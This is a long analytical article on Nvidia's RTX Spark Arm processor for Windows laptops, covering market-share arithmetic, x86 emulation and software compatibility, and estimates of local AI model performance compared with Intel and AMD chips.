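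1. Jon Peddie Research counted 60.8 million client processors in the third quarter of 2026, 6.5% fewer than a year earlier. That implies about 65.0 million in the third quarter of 2025. Adding the 2.7% growth it reported for the following quarter gives 66.8 million x86 chips at the end of 2025.
2. If those were 86.7% of all client processors, the total was 66.8 / 0.867 = 77.0 million. The Arm chips numbered about 10.2 million.
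3. Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018, so this step needs an assumption. With 7 million Macs and 2 million Arm Chromebooks, 1.2 million chips remain for Windows on Arm.
4. As a share of PCs other than Macs and Arm Chromebooks, that is 1.2 / (66.8 + 1.2), or 1.8%. The x86 chips have the other 98.2%.

The result is very sensitive to the assumption in step 3. If there were half a million more Macs and half a million more Arm Chromebooks than assumed, Windows on Arm would shrink to 0.2 million machines, or 0.3%. With half a million fewer of each, it would be 2.2 million, or 3.2%. An error of one percentage point in Mercury's 13.3% would change the Windows on Arm figure by about another 0.9 million. The calculation also mixes two firms' data, and it counts x86 Chromebooks as Windows PCs, which slightly understates Windows on Arm's share.

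The subtraction shows that Arm had not taken a large part of the Windows market before Nvidia arrived, although a reader could easily conclude otherwise from the 13.3%. It cannot show whether Windows on Arm was a tiny niche or a slightly larger one.

The estimate is also a year old, and Mercury considers its Arm figures uncertain. In June, TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record* predicted that the popularity of Apple's MacBook Neo and the arrival of RTX Spark would raise those figures. A higher Arm figure for late 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of Nvidia's success unless Mac sales were also known.

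### How many chips make one percent

Jon Peddie Research's total for the third quarter of 2026 is 68.93 million x86 chips, including 8.13 million server chips. The other 60.8 million were client processors, and one percent of those, 608,000, is the number to compare with sales of RTX Spark.

One percent of a quarter's x86 client chips is 608,000. To displace that many with Nvidia-based laptops alone, PC makers would have to sell about $1.6 billion worth in three months, even at the lowest launch price of $2,599. Sales to people who would otherwise have bought a Mac wouldn't count toward that total.

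If desktops took the same proportion of client chips in the third quarter as in the second, they accounted for about 14 million. Intel's five-point gain in desktop share amounts to about 700,000 chips. Ordinary shifts between Intel and AMD can therefore involve as many chips as a very good first quarter for Nvidia.

### How share moves without a new rival

In 2025 Intel moved some of its manufacturing capacity from PC processors to server processors, where demand was growing quickly. The effects began to show in the third quarter, when Intel's shipments of entry-level laptop chips and embedded chips fell sharply, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD continues to chip away at Intel's x86 market share*. Switching a factory from one kind of chip to another takes several months, and output dips in the meantime. Mercury said the shift hit laptop processors hardest.

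Intel's share of x86 laptop chips fell from 78.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 74.0% in the fourth and 71.7% in the first quarter of 2026, partly because Intel couldn't make enough chips. This decline happened before anyone could buy an RTX Spark laptop.

Shipment figures show roughly how much each company contributes to such a change. Of every 100 chips shipped for PCs and servers in the first quarter of 2025, Intel shipped 75.6 and AMD 24.4. Over the following year, AMD's shipments rose by nearly 17% and Intel's fell by more than 10%, according to HotHardware. That gives AMD about 28.5 and Intel about 68.0, so Intel's share is 70.4%, close to the 70.0% Mercury reported. If Intel had kept shipping 75.6, AMD's growth alone would have reduced Intel's share to 72.6%.

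By this arithmetic, AMD's growth accounts for somewhat more than half of Intel's loss. Some of that growth may not reflect a preference for AMD, because a PC maker that can't get enough Intel chips may order AMD's instead. Shipment data can't separate those orders from the ones AMD would have won anyway.

Intel added capacity for millions more laptop chips in the second quarter of 2026, and AMD still gained a little. Laptop demand then weakened, and both companies' laptop shipments fell by more than 10% in the third quarter, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 5,1 százalékpontot nyert az asztali processzorok piacán* (2026). Mercury tentatively attributes Intel's sudden gain in desktops to Intel redirecting chips it could no longer sell for laptops. AMD also depends more on gaming PCs, which were held back by a shortage of graphics cards.

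### What to watch in the first quarters of sales

The most useful figure would be the number of Arm processors shipped for Windows PCs, compared with the same quarter a year earlier. If Mercury doesn't publish it, the best substitute is its estimate for all Arm client processors minus those in Macs and Chromebooks. Using the same method each time would cancel some of the errors. Either figure would include Qualcomm's chips, so Nvidia's part would need a further estimate.

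Arm's share of shipments is a less reliable measure than the number of Arm chips shipped, particularly now. McCarron says Intel and AMD have indicated that client shipments will fall by more than 20% in the fourth quarter. If x86 client shipments fell by a fifth, from 60.8 million to 48.6 million, and Arm shipments stayed at 10 million, Arm's share would rise from 14.1% to 17.1%. Many people would credit Nvidia for the increase, even though Arm shipments hadn't grown.

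Mercury's fourth-quarter figures should appear around the middle of February 2027, if it keeps to its recent schedule. They will cover the launch, when PC makers had to stock shops and warehouses with RTX Spark machines regardless of demand. The figures for the first quarter of 2027 will be more informative, because PC makers will order more chips only if the first batch is selling.

Nvidia's share of all Windows PCs will probably stay small in both quarters because of the price. Sales data for Windows laptops above $2,000 would show much sooner whether buyers are switching. If RTX Spark took a fifth of that segment, Intel and AMD would have good reason to worry about the cheaper versions, even if x86 still held 97% of the Windows market.

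## Checking whether software still ties Windows buyers to x86

Arm's small share of Windows PCs could be due to software that kept buyers on x86, or to a lack of Arm laptops worth switching to. By October 2026, software was still a serious obstacle to switching for people who play certain online games and for companies with unusual accessories or their own programs, but probably not for ordinary office work or most photo and video editing.

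### Why x86 lasted

A developer can often make an Arm version of a program by recompiling the same source code with a different setting. Android Authority points out that this helps only with new and updated programs, and that many older ones may never get an Arm version. Their developers may have gone out of business or may see no profit in the work. Some programs also contain components from another company, which has to recompile those first.

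Drivers are a harder problem. A driver is software that lets Windows operate a particular device, such as a printer or an audio interface. Windows includes drivers for many common devices, but manufacturers have to supply the rest, and the maker of a ten-year-old scanner earns nothing by writing a new driver. Companies also have security software, remote-access tools and old programs written for a single department.

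These gaps add up because a buyer needs all of their programs to work. Suppose each program has a 95% chance of working on Arm, independently of the others. Someone who uses 20 programs then has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all of them work. At 99% per program, the chance is 82%. A 95% compatibility rate would therefore leave most buyers who use 20 programs with at least one that doesn't work, a risk they can avoid by buying another x86 PC.

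### How Windows runs an x86 program on an Arm chip

Since 2024, Windows on Arm has used an emulator called Prism. Based on Microsoft's documentation, a 64-bit x86 program runs as follows.

1. Windows reads a label in the program's file that identifies its instruction set. A native program runs directly, while an x86 program starts under Prism.
2. Prism takes a block of x86 instructions, translates it into Arm instructions and optimizes the result.
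3. The processor runs the translated block. When the program reaches a part that has no translation yet, Prism translates that part too.
4. Windows saves the translated blocks in a cache, so it can reuse them the next time the program starts. It keeps a separate cache for each component, and another program that uses the same component can benefit the first time it runs.
5. When the program needs something from Windows, such as opening a file, it calls system code that Microsoft has already compiled for Arm.

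The program normally can't detect that it is running on an Arm chip. If it checks the PC's processor type, Windows returns the details of an emulated x86 processor.

Until recently, the x86 processor that Prism emulates lacked AVX and AVX2, two of the many extensions Intel and AMD have made to x86. They let a single instruction do the same calculation on several numbers at once, and creative programs and games use them heavily. Sweetgall (2025), in *Windows on Arm runs more apps and games with new Prism update*, gives the example of Ableton Live 12, a music program that could not be installed because it needs AVX. Microsoft added the extensions to Prism in December 2025, after trying them out with Adobe Premiere Pro, as OSnews reported. Ableton Live then installed and ran without any changes by its developer. A compatibility test from 2024 may therefore list programs as broken that now work.

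#### What emulation costs

Translated code usually needs more instructions than a native program to do the same work, and the translation takes time. Microsoft's *Windows on Arm FAQs* acknowledges the overhead and recommends native versions for better speed and battery life. The overhead depends largely on how much of the work runs on the processor cores, because the graphics processor has its own instruction set and Prism doesn't translate what runs there.

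For example, suppose that for each frame of a game the processor cores take 8 milliseconds and the graphics processor takes 14. They work at the same time, so the slower one determines the frame rate, which is 1,000 / 14, or about 71 frames per second. If emulation makes the processor cores take 40% longer, they finish in 11.2 milliseconds, which is still less than 14, so the frame rate doesn't change.

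If the player lowers the picture quality so that the graphics work takes only 7 milliseconds, a native version would run at 1,000 / 8 = 125 frames per second and the emulated one at 1,000 / 11.2 = 89. Competitive players often choose such settings, so they are more likely to notice emulation than someone playing a slow, beautiful game at high resolution.

Nvidia makes the same argument in PC Gamer's *Developers are creating Arm game ports, wholly Arm-native versions, and Prism-optimised updates*. It expects little effect on games limited by the graphics processor. That is reasonable, but not every game is limited that way.

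### Drivers and anti-cheat software

Prism can't translate code that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which manages memory and hardware for every other program. Microsoft says any part of a program that runs there, such as a driver, must be compiled for Arm. Prism works inside ordinary programs and relies on the kernel to run them. A driver in the kernel is effectively part of Windows and has to work directly with the Arm code around it.

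This is why an old accounting program may work on an Arm PC while an old scanner doesn't. According to Microsoft's FAQ, printer drivers must also be native, even when they run outside the kernel, and an x86 setup program can't install an Arm driver. A manufacturer with a working Arm driver could therefore still give customers an installer that fails.

The same restriction affects online games. Many include anti-cheat software, which looks for programs such as those that aim a player's weapon automatically. Cheating programs sometimes hide in the kernel, so the anti-cheat software runs there too. If it can't start, the game may not start either, or may block the player from online matches, even when Prism could run the rest of the game well.

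Tom's Hardware reported that under Nvidia's plan, games would still run under emulation while their anti-cheat software ran natively. Publishers wouldn't have to rebuild their games for Arm, but anti-cheat companies would have to rebuild their software. Many games can use the same company's anti-cheat software, so whether they are playable on the platform can depend on when that company releases an Arm version.

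### Earlier Windows PCs with Arm chips

Microsoft's first attempt, Windows RT, came out in 2012 on a tablet called Surface, with a processor from Nvidia. Windows RT had no emulator, so buyers couldn't use the desktop programs they already owned. They got a version of Microsoft Office and could install apps from Microsoft's new app store. Developers couldn't fix this by recompiling, because Microsoft didn't allow other companies' desktop programs on Windows RT. In 2013 Microsoft took a $900 million charge on its inventory of the tablets.

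The 2019 Surface Pro X, which had a chip that Microsoft developed with Qualcomm, could at first emulate only older, 32-bit x86 programs. By then many important programs came only in 64-bit versions. Microsoft's *ARM-based Surface devices FAQ* explains that 64-bit x86 programs won't run on Windows 10 Arm devices and that some antivirus programs can't be installed. Accessories need a driver that is built into Windows or has an Arm version. Windows 11 added emulation of 64-bit programs in 2021.

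Qualcomm's Snapdragon X laptops followed in 2024 as the first PCs with Microsoft's Copilot+ label. Shortly before they went on sale, PC Gamer's *Microsoft reckons its new Prism x86 emulation for Arm PCs* called emulation the "big question mark" over the project.

Writers disagree about software compatibility on these laptops. OSnews described it as sometimes "very hit-or-miss", especially for games, while Thurrott's *Microsoft Touts Windows on Arm Ahead of Nvidia RTX Spark* says it has been excellent from the start and that buyers' ideas about it are out of date. Both could be right about different users, since someone who wrote documents and browsed the web in 2024 would rarely have noticed a problem, while someone who bought the laptop for games would have noticed one almost immediately.

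Windows Latest (2026) agrees that perception is now the bigger problem. People who had a bad experience in 2024 probably haven't followed every update since, so they may reject RTX Spark over faults that Microsoft has fixed. The article's claim that compatibility problems are now "almost nil" calls for some caution, because it comes from an advocate of Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. But the point about reputation is plausible, so Intel and AMD could keep some customers for a while after the technical reason to stay with x86 has gone.

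### Why Apple's switch was easier

Apple began the Mac's switch to Arm in 2020 and supplied an emulator, Rosetta 2, to run existing programs. Windows Latest says most developers released Arm versions within a year or two because they had only one Arm-based Mac platform to support.

Controlling both the computer and the operating system helped Apple in other ways. Apple had already dropped 32-bit programs and had begun moving other companies' software out of the Mac's kernel, so it had fewer old programs to carry over. It designed its chips to follow an x86 rule about the order in which data reaches memory, so translated programs need fewer instructions. Most importantly, developers who ignored Arm would eventually have no new Macs to sell software for.

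Windows developers face no such deadline. Even if Windows on Arm triples its share, most of their customers will still have x86 PCs. Developers can also put off an Arm version for longer because Prism will probably run their x86 program anyway. Emulation makes Arm PCs easier to sell but weakens the incentive to write native software for them. Apple's emulator had the same side effect, but Apple could expect sales of new Macs to push developers to write native versions.

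Microsoft and Nvidia have copied one part of Apple's method by fitting the chip and the emulator to each other. Nvidia told PC Gamer that it had worked with Microsoft for years and designed RTX Spark with knowledge of how Prism works. Windows Latest reports that Microsoft, which had previously tuned Prism specifically for Qualcomm's processors, has adjusted it for the new chip.

### What the four partners contribute

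#### Microsoft

Microsoft has worked on the compatibility problem through Prism and App Assure, a program that helps developers make and test Arm versions of their apps. In August 2026, Microsoft counted over 7,000 verified apps and games in the Works on Windows on Arm catalog (*Expanding the Windows on Arm app ecosystem across key workloads*). Most of that progress must have come from Qualcomm's years on the platform, since nobody could yet buy an RTX Spark PC.

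Nvidia's entry gives Microsoft a stronger alternative to the MacBook Pro and another processor supplier. Microsoft also sells its own RTX Spark laptop, the Surface Laptop Ultra. But it has no reason to want Intel or AMD to fail, because it earns money from Windows whichever processor a PC uses. Microsoft's *Windows PC gaming in 2025* (2025) describes close work with AMD on handheld gaming PCs and with Qualcomm on anti-cheat software. A feature that sharpens the picture in games appeared first on Qualcomm's chips, and Microsoft then planned to bring it to an AMD-based handheld.

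#### Arm

Arm's licenses let Nvidia build a PC processor without Intel's and AMD's x86 patents. Nvidia also starts with some existing Windows software, because Qualcomm's chips use the same instruction set. A program that a developer recompiled for a Snapdragon laptop in 2024 should generally run natively on Nvidia's RTX Spark too.

Arm collects license fees and royalties, so it earns more when more Arm-based PCs are sold, whether Nvidia or Qualcomm supplies the chips. Arm also works with its x86 rivals. AMD uses Arm cores in some of its chips for industrial equipment, and Intel agreed in 2023 to work with Arm so that customers could have Arm-based chips made in Intel's factories.

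#### MediaTek

MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, helped design the 20-core processor, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft announces the Surface Laptop Ultra powered by NVIDIA RTX SPARK* (2026). MediaTek has long experience of fitting many functions into a battery-powered chip, whereas Nvidia designs processors for data centers, where a chip can draw hundreds of watts. MediaTek's contribution has little to do with software. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* even calls the product the "MediaTek N1X".

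MediaTek, which previously sold PC processors mainly for Chromebooks, gets a place in expensive Windows laptops. It competes with Qualcomm in phones, but it has worked with AMD on Wi-Fi parts for laptops and with Intel on 5G modems, so neither AMD nor Intel is likely to treat it as an enemy over one chip.

#### Nvidia

Nvidia brings the graphics processor and the software that depends on it. The most important part is CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on graphics processors, because many AI and 3D programs require it or run best with it. Snapdragon laptops don't have CUDA, so the people most likely to spend $2,599 on a laptop for AI or 3D work previously had little reason to consider Windows on Arm.

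CUDA support on RTX Spark removes a reason to avoid Arm, but it doesn't give most buyers a reason to leave x86, because CUDA also works on any Intel or AMD laptop with an Nvidia graphics chip. The exception is buyers whose programs need more memory than a separate graphics chip has, since RTX Spark's unified memory could help them.

Nvidia's other asset is its influence over game makers, most of whose PC customers have Nvidia graphics. PC Gamer's *This is me playing Alan Wake 2's native Arm build* reported that Nvidia engineers helped the studio Remedy make a native Arm version of the game. RTX Spark also has the support of a group of publishers and developers unlike any that Qualcomm had attracted. Riot Games, Krafton, NetEase and Xbox joined in the spring, and Nvidia announced in August that Electronic Arts, Ubisoft and Embark Studios had joined too.

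Other developers get guides and a forum. According to the notes for NVIDIA's *RTX Spark Developer Preview*, compiling PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, could freeze or restart the machine. Such faults are normal in a preview, but anyone buying the laptop for AI work should first check that Nvidia has fixed this one.

Nvidia stands to sell the processor as well as the graphics, but it can keep working with Intel because it also earns money from Intel laptops with Nvidia graphics.

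### What worked in October 2026

Reviewers found few problems with ordinary programs. Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, listed three drawbacks of the chip, of which only "Some Anti-Cheat Incompatibility" concerned compatibility. Windows Central noted that Adobe, Blender and anti-cheat companies had prepared their software for the launch. Adobe Photoshop and Premiere run natively, according to IT Brief UK's summary of Microsoft's June list of supported software.

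Games are the largest known gap remaining. Schilling's *Spielen auf RTX Spark* reported hundreds of supported titles at launch, but *Call of Duty* wasn't among them. Microsoft announced on 7 October that the series and its anti-cheat software would support Arm in 2027 (Devine 2026, *Call of Duty will be on RTX Spark at some point*). Microsoft owns *Call of Duty* and has the strongest interest in Windows on Arm, yet it couldn't get one of its biggest games ready in time.

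Other games are gaining support one at a time. Kicevski (2026) reported in *007 First Light Is Now Playable on NVIDIA RTX Spark Laptops* that the game became playable on the day the laptops went on sale. *Fortnite* already worked in a demonstration that a writer tried for 91mobiles' *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark made me believe in ARM gaming*. *Valorant* did not, because the anti-cheat software from its publisher, Riot Games, didn't support Windows on Arm at the time. Nvidia told PC Gamer in June that *Valorant* was coming but gave no date, so anyone who plays it should look for Riot's confirmation before buying.

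TweakTown reported that Electronic Arts' anti-cheat software, Javelin, would support RTX Spark at launch, and mentioned *Battlefield 6* and *EA Sports FC 26* as games that need it. NVIDIA's announcement lists *F1 25* and *Apex Legends* but neither of those two. Such games need native anti-cheat software, but the publisher also has to enable it for each one. *Fortnite*, for instance, remains unavailable on Linux because its publisher has chosen not to allow it, even though the game's main anti-cheat product supports Linux.

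Most other games will run under emulation. In August, Gizmodo expected that to include most of a typical library on Steam, the largest PC game store. They may run well. The writer who tried *Alan Wake 2* for PC Gamer also played emulated versions of *Pragmata* and an *Indiana Jones* game and noticed little difference. But Nvidia controlled that demonstration and didn't let the writer explore the settings. After independent tests, Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* concluded that gaming "isn't its strong suit", which could reflect speed as well as compatibility.

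#### Figures that are easy to misread

Microsoft says that over 85% of the games in Xbox Game Pass, its subscription service, work on Arm PCs. TweakTown's *Microsoft makes the Xbox app available on Windows 11 for Arm* reported that figure well before the launch of RTX Spark, so it doesn't include anything Nvidia's chip has added. The figure also covers only the games Microsoft offers through Game Pass, and it gives an obscure game the same weight as a popular one. If a player's five favorite games were a random sample of that catalog, the chance that all five were compatible would be about 44% (0.85⁵).

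The catalog's 7,000 verified titles probably include most of the programs people use every day, but the total also can't show whether a particular buyer's programs are among them. Windows Latest reports that Jensen Huang claimed RTX Spark would run every app that has ever run on Windows. That claim is wrong, since RTX Spark doesn't yet run *Call of Duty*.

Software described as "supported" on Windows on Arm may still run under emulation. Windows Latest includes MATLAB, a program for engineers and scientists, in a list of software that is now native. But IT Brief UK reported that Microsoft's June list has MATLAB as officially supported through Prism, which is an emulator. MATLAB may have gained a native version over the summer, but an engineer who runs calculations for hours should check before paying for a faster processor.

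### Sorting a buyer's software

The check is simple, though it can be tedious.

1. List every program on the current PC, including plug-ins and things that are needed only once a year, such as tax software. Windows shows most of them under "Installed apps" in its settings.
2. List every accessory, and note whether it works with a driver built into Windows or needs one from the manufacturer.
3. Look up each program in the Works on Windows on Arm catalog and on the developer's own site. Check the date of any report that says it doesn't work.
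4. Put each program under native, emulated or broken. A driver can only be native or broken.
5. For an online game, look up its anti-cheat software separately.
6. Try the important emulated programs on an Arm PC that can be returned. Task Manager can show which instruction set each running program uses. If a program misbehaves, Windows has compatibility settings that may help. One of them, Microsoft explains, stops Windows from reusing saved translations, which makes the program slower.
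7. For everything that is broken, work out what a replacement would cost.

How much a broken item matters depends on how much its owner relies on it, so counting the broken items isn't enough. For example, an architect whose only design program fails isn't helped by forty other programs that work, and a broken game that the owner hasn't opened since 2022 doesn't matter.

#### An office user

A consultant who edits photos as a hobby might end up with the following list.

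| Item | Category | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Word, Excel and Teams | Native | Nothing |
| Web browser | Native | Nothing |
| Photoshop | Native | Check any old plug-ins |
| Ten-year-old invoicing program | Emulated | Test it once |
| Home printer | Native driver in Windows | Nothing |
| Label printer | Broken, x86 driver only | Replace it |

If a new label printer costs $150, leaving x86 would cost the consultant roughly that much and take an hour or two of checking. That is a small extra expense on a $2,599 laptop. The consultant would have little software-related reason to stay with Intel or AMD and would decide mainly on price, speed and battery life.

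Plug-ins need a separate check because an ordinary native Arm program can't load x86 plug-ins. Developers can avoid this problem with Arm64EC, a format that Microsoft says lets Arm and x86 code run in the same program. Microsoft used it for Office to keep existing 64-bit add-ins working. If a program doesn't use Arm64EC, switching to its native version can break a plug-in that worked under emulation.

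#### A game player

On the evidence so far, *Alan Wake 2* runs natively, *Fortnite* works with native anti-cheat software, and *Pragmata* runs under emulation. *Call of Duty* will not work until 2027.

Whether this person is tied to x86 depends almost entirely on *Call of Duty*. If they play it most evenings, RTX Spark won't meet their needs for now, even though their other three games work. Streaming may help where a game offers it, because the game runs on a remote server and only the picture is sent to the laptop. TweakTown notes that Microsoft recommends this for Game Pass titles that don't yet run locally. But streaming adds a delay between a button press and its result on screen, which matters most in the competitive games that anti-cheat software keeps off Arm. It also leaves the laptop's expensive graphics processor unused.

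When one anti-cheat company adds support for Windows on Arm, several popular games may become playable within weeks, so a check from October will be out of date by the spring.

#### A company

A company should begin with the software it installs on every PC, because a single program there that doesn't work on Arm rules out the whole purchase. This software usually includes security, remote access and device-management tools. Microsoft lists Arm support from CrowdStrike, Cisco, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, among others. A company that uses these products can probably run them on Arm PCs, though it should confirm that the Arm versions have the features it relies on.

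A company will have more trouble checking the software and devices that Microsoft doesn't know about, such as warehouse barcode scanners or a program that controls a factory machine. If the company uses 200 programs and each has an independent 99% chance of working on Arm, the chance that all of them work is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The company can run some incompatible programs on an x86 server and let employees use them remotely, or give Arm laptops only to employees who don't need those programs.

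Testing is expensive per laptop mainly for companies that buy only a few. If checking each of the 200 programs takes two hours, and an hour costs $60, the company spends $24,000. That is $24 per laptop if it buys 1,000, but $1,200 if it buys only 20 for its video team, almost half the price of the cheapest RTX Spark model. A sensible company would test only the programs the video team uses, and might find that nothing important breaks. To switch the rest of its staff, it would have to pay for the remaining tests, and few companies will do that before Nvidia offers versions cheap enough to buy for everyone.

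## Comparing RTX Spark with Intel and AMD chips

A buyer whose programs all run on Arm can choose by speed, battery life and price. The October reviews found RTX Spark several times faster than AMD's most similar chip at some AI work, and about as fast as a mid-range gaming laptop in many games. Its processor cores impressed reviewers much less. The machines they tested had far more memory than the $2,599 model.

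Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H goes into thin laptops and has fairly strong integrated graphics, while its Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus goes into gaming laptops, usually with a separate Nvidia graphics chip. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, code-named Strix Halo, is the x86 chip most like RTX Spark. It has 16 processor cores and a large graphics processor and, like RTX Spark, lets them share up to 128 GB of unified memory.

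### What is in the chip

The full version of RTX Spark has ten fast Arm Cortex-X925 cores and ten smaller Cortex-A725 cores that use less power, according to TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026). It also has 6,144 graphics cores, but that number can't be compared with the number of processor cores because graphics cores are far simpler and work in large groups on the same instruction.

NVIDIA lists two versions for laptops and one for desktops.

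| | Full laptop version | Smaller laptop version | Desktop version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Graphics cores | 6,144 | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Maximum memory | 128 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Power | 45–80 W | 45–80 W | 140 W |

The smaller version has two fewer processor cores and one-sixth fewer graphics cores, and it supports half as much memory, but it keeps CUDA and the same gaming features.

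Timm's *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* traces RTX Spark's design to the GB10, a chip that Nvidia released in 2025 in DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop for AI developers. Tests of DGX Spark are a useful guide to RTX Spark, but the GB10 can use 140 watts there, so a laptop will be slower at anything limited by power.

#### The petaflop

Nvidia advertises up to one petaflop of AI performance, or a million billion calculations a second. The figure assumes FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits, which allows only 16 values. A footnote on Microsoft's *Surface Laptop Ultra* page describes the figure as theoretical and dependent on sparsity.

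Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The chip can do this only if a model's developer has set half of the model's numbers to zero in a regular pattern, which few developers do. Without sparsity, the chip's peak speed is half a petaflop (500 trillion calculations a second) at 4 bits, about 250 trillion at 8 bits and about 125 trillion at 16. Comparing a rival's 8-bit figure without sparsity to Nvidia's petaflop therefore requires multiplying the rival's figure by four.

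The smaller version would reach about 0.83 petaflops at the same clock speed, because it has five sixths of the graphics cores.

### Why memory matters for AI on a laptop

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that its developer set by training it. To run the model quickly, a PC has to keep these in memory that the graphics processor can reach directly. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, the sum is:

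70 billion × 4 bits / 8 bits per byte = 35 GB

The graphics processor in an RTX Spark laptop can use up to 96 GB of memory if the machine has 128 GB, or up to 48 GB if it has 64 GB, according to TweakPC. The rest is for Windows and other programs. The laptop version of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070, a common separate graphics chip, has at most 12 GB.

The model also needs memory to process a conversation. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. For Llama 3.3 70B, a widely used model of this size, these results take about 0.33 MB per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words, needs another 10.7 GB, which brings the total to about 46 GB.

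That barely fits in the 48 GB available on a 64 GB machine. Most 4-bit files also contain scaling factors that make them 10% or 20% larger, which brings the total to around 50 GB. The user then has to shorten the conversation or compress the working data.

Microsoft sells its RTX Spark laptop with five memory sizes. In the two largest, graphics can use three quarters of the memory. If the same share applies to the other three, the limits are as follows.

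| Memory in the laptop | Available to graphics | Largest 4-bit model, before working space |
|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 18 GB | 36 billion parameters |
| 32 GB | 24 GB | 48 billion |
| 48 GB | 36 GB | 72 billion |
| 64 GB | 48 GB | 96 billion |
| 128 GB | 96 GB | 192 billion |

The $2,599 version has 24 GB of memory, too little to hold the 70-billion-parameter model. It can still hold larger models than a laptop with a 12 GB graphics chip. However, the 18 GB it can use for models comes out of the memory that Windows needs, whereas the other laptop has separate memory for Windows.

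Many people don't need a model this large. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review*, a test of AMD's own desktop for AI developers, divides its language-model tests into small, medium and large, and says the small models should run on graphics cards with 16 GB of memory or less. Someone satisfied with a small model gains little from 128 GB.

### Estimating how fast a model writes

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the graphics processor has to read every parameter from memory. Some models, discussed below, are exceptions. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory delivers data, therefore sets an upper limit on how fast the model can write.

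1. RTX Spark's memory connection is 256 bits wide, and each of its lines carries about 8.53 billion bits a second. That makes 256 × 8.53 / 8 = 273 GB per second. Notebookinfo's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X 6144-Core GPU Grafikkarte* lists 273.2 GB per second, and NVIDIA gives 273 for DGX Spark.
2. The model from the earlier example has 35 GB to read per token.
3. The limit is 273 / 35 = 7.8 tokens a second.
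4. At about 0.76 words per token, that is 5.9 words a second.

Real speeds are lower. Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Spark “AI Supercomputer” Versus AMD Strix Halo Mini PCs* reported that GMKtec, which makes small PCs with AMD's chip, measured 4.67 tokens a second with Llama 3.3 70B on Nvidia's GB10. This is 60% of the limit, or 3.6 words a second, a little slower than most people read. That speed is acceptable for chat but tedious when an AI agent has to write thousands of words of code before anyone sees a result.

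GMKtec's machine, with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, generated 4.9 tokens per second. GMKtec had a reason to publish a test that favored AMD, but the calculation also predicts nearly equal speeds, because AMD's memory bandwidth is 256 GB per second, only 6% less than Nvidia's.

The petaflop makes almost no difference here because the graphics processor spends nearly all of its time waiting for data from memory. Producing one token takes about two calculations per parameter, or 140 billion. At half a petaflop, those calculations would take 0.28 milliseconds, while reading 35 GB from memory takes 128 milliseconds.

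#### Reading a prompt

Before a model writes anything, it must process the user's prompt, which may include long documents. It can process many of the prompt's tokens together, so it uses each parameter it reads from memory in many calculations. The speed of the graphics processor therefore matters much more at this stage, and Nvidia's graphics processor is faster than AMD's.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* found that DGX Spark processed prompts much faster than the AMD machine and generally generated text faster too, especially in long conversations. The results were closest with Gemma 3 27B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. In the longest conversations, AMD's chip took twice as long to generate the same amount of text and used twice as much energy per token. In short ones, the two chips used about the same energy.

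#### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many newer models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. GPT-OSS 120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, needs about 60 GB of memory but uses only about 5 billion parameters per token. RTX Spark therefore has to read only about 2.6 GB per token, which raises its limit to about 105 tokens a second.

This limit is less realistic than the one for the 70-billion-parameter model, because other delays take up a larger share of the time. The same calculation gives the smaller GPT-OSS 20B a limit of about 150 tokens a second, but GMKtec measured 60 on the GB10, which is still fast enough for most agents. Models like these suit computers with plenty of fairly slow memory, such as those with RTX Spark or AMD's chip.

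#### Other x86 laptops

Most Intel and AMD laptop chips have a narrower memory connection than RTX Spark. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Spark vs. Apple M5 Pro* describes RTX Spark's connection as twice as wide as the mainstream kind. At the same memory speed, an ordinary x86 laptop would have 137 GB per second of memory bandwidth, which would limit it to 3.9 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, if the model fit in memory.

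A separate graphics card has less memory than RTX Spark but more bandwidth. The desktop RTX 5070 has 12 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 672 GB per second, according to Tom's Hardware, so it can generate text about two and a half times as fast as RTX Spark when the model fits. When it doesn't, the rest has to go into the PC's main memory. If 12 GB of the 35 GB is on the card and the other 23 GB is in main memory at 100 GB per second, reading everything takes 12/672 + 23/100 = 0.25 seconds, and the limit drops to 4 tokens a second.

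TweakPC says graphics cards slow almost to a standstill when they run out of memory. The calculation suggests that a well-configured desktop would generate text at about half RTX Spark's speed and fall further behind when processing long prompts.

### What the October reviews measured

Two German tests provide the most useful comparisons with x86 chips. Timm tested an ASUS ProArt P16 for ComputerBase, and Schilling tested Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra for Hardwareluxx (*Von Gaming bis Agentic AI*). TweakPC collected the main results of both tests.

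| Test | Machine | Rival | Result for RTX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent analyzing data with Qwen3 8B | Surface | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 57 seconds against 215 |
| Making images with Flux 2 Small 4B | Surface | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 37.7 a minute against 5.4 |
| Four games | Surface | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | About 15% faster on average |
| *Gears of War: E-Day* | ProArt | RTX 5070 Laptop | Up to 20% slower |
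| Rendering in Blender | ProArt | Apple M6 | 20% faster |

#### Processor speed

Chiappetta praised RTX Spark's speed when all its cores work together but listed low single-core scores as a drawback. Single-core speed affects how quickly a PC responds, because many everyday tasks can't be divided among 20 cores.

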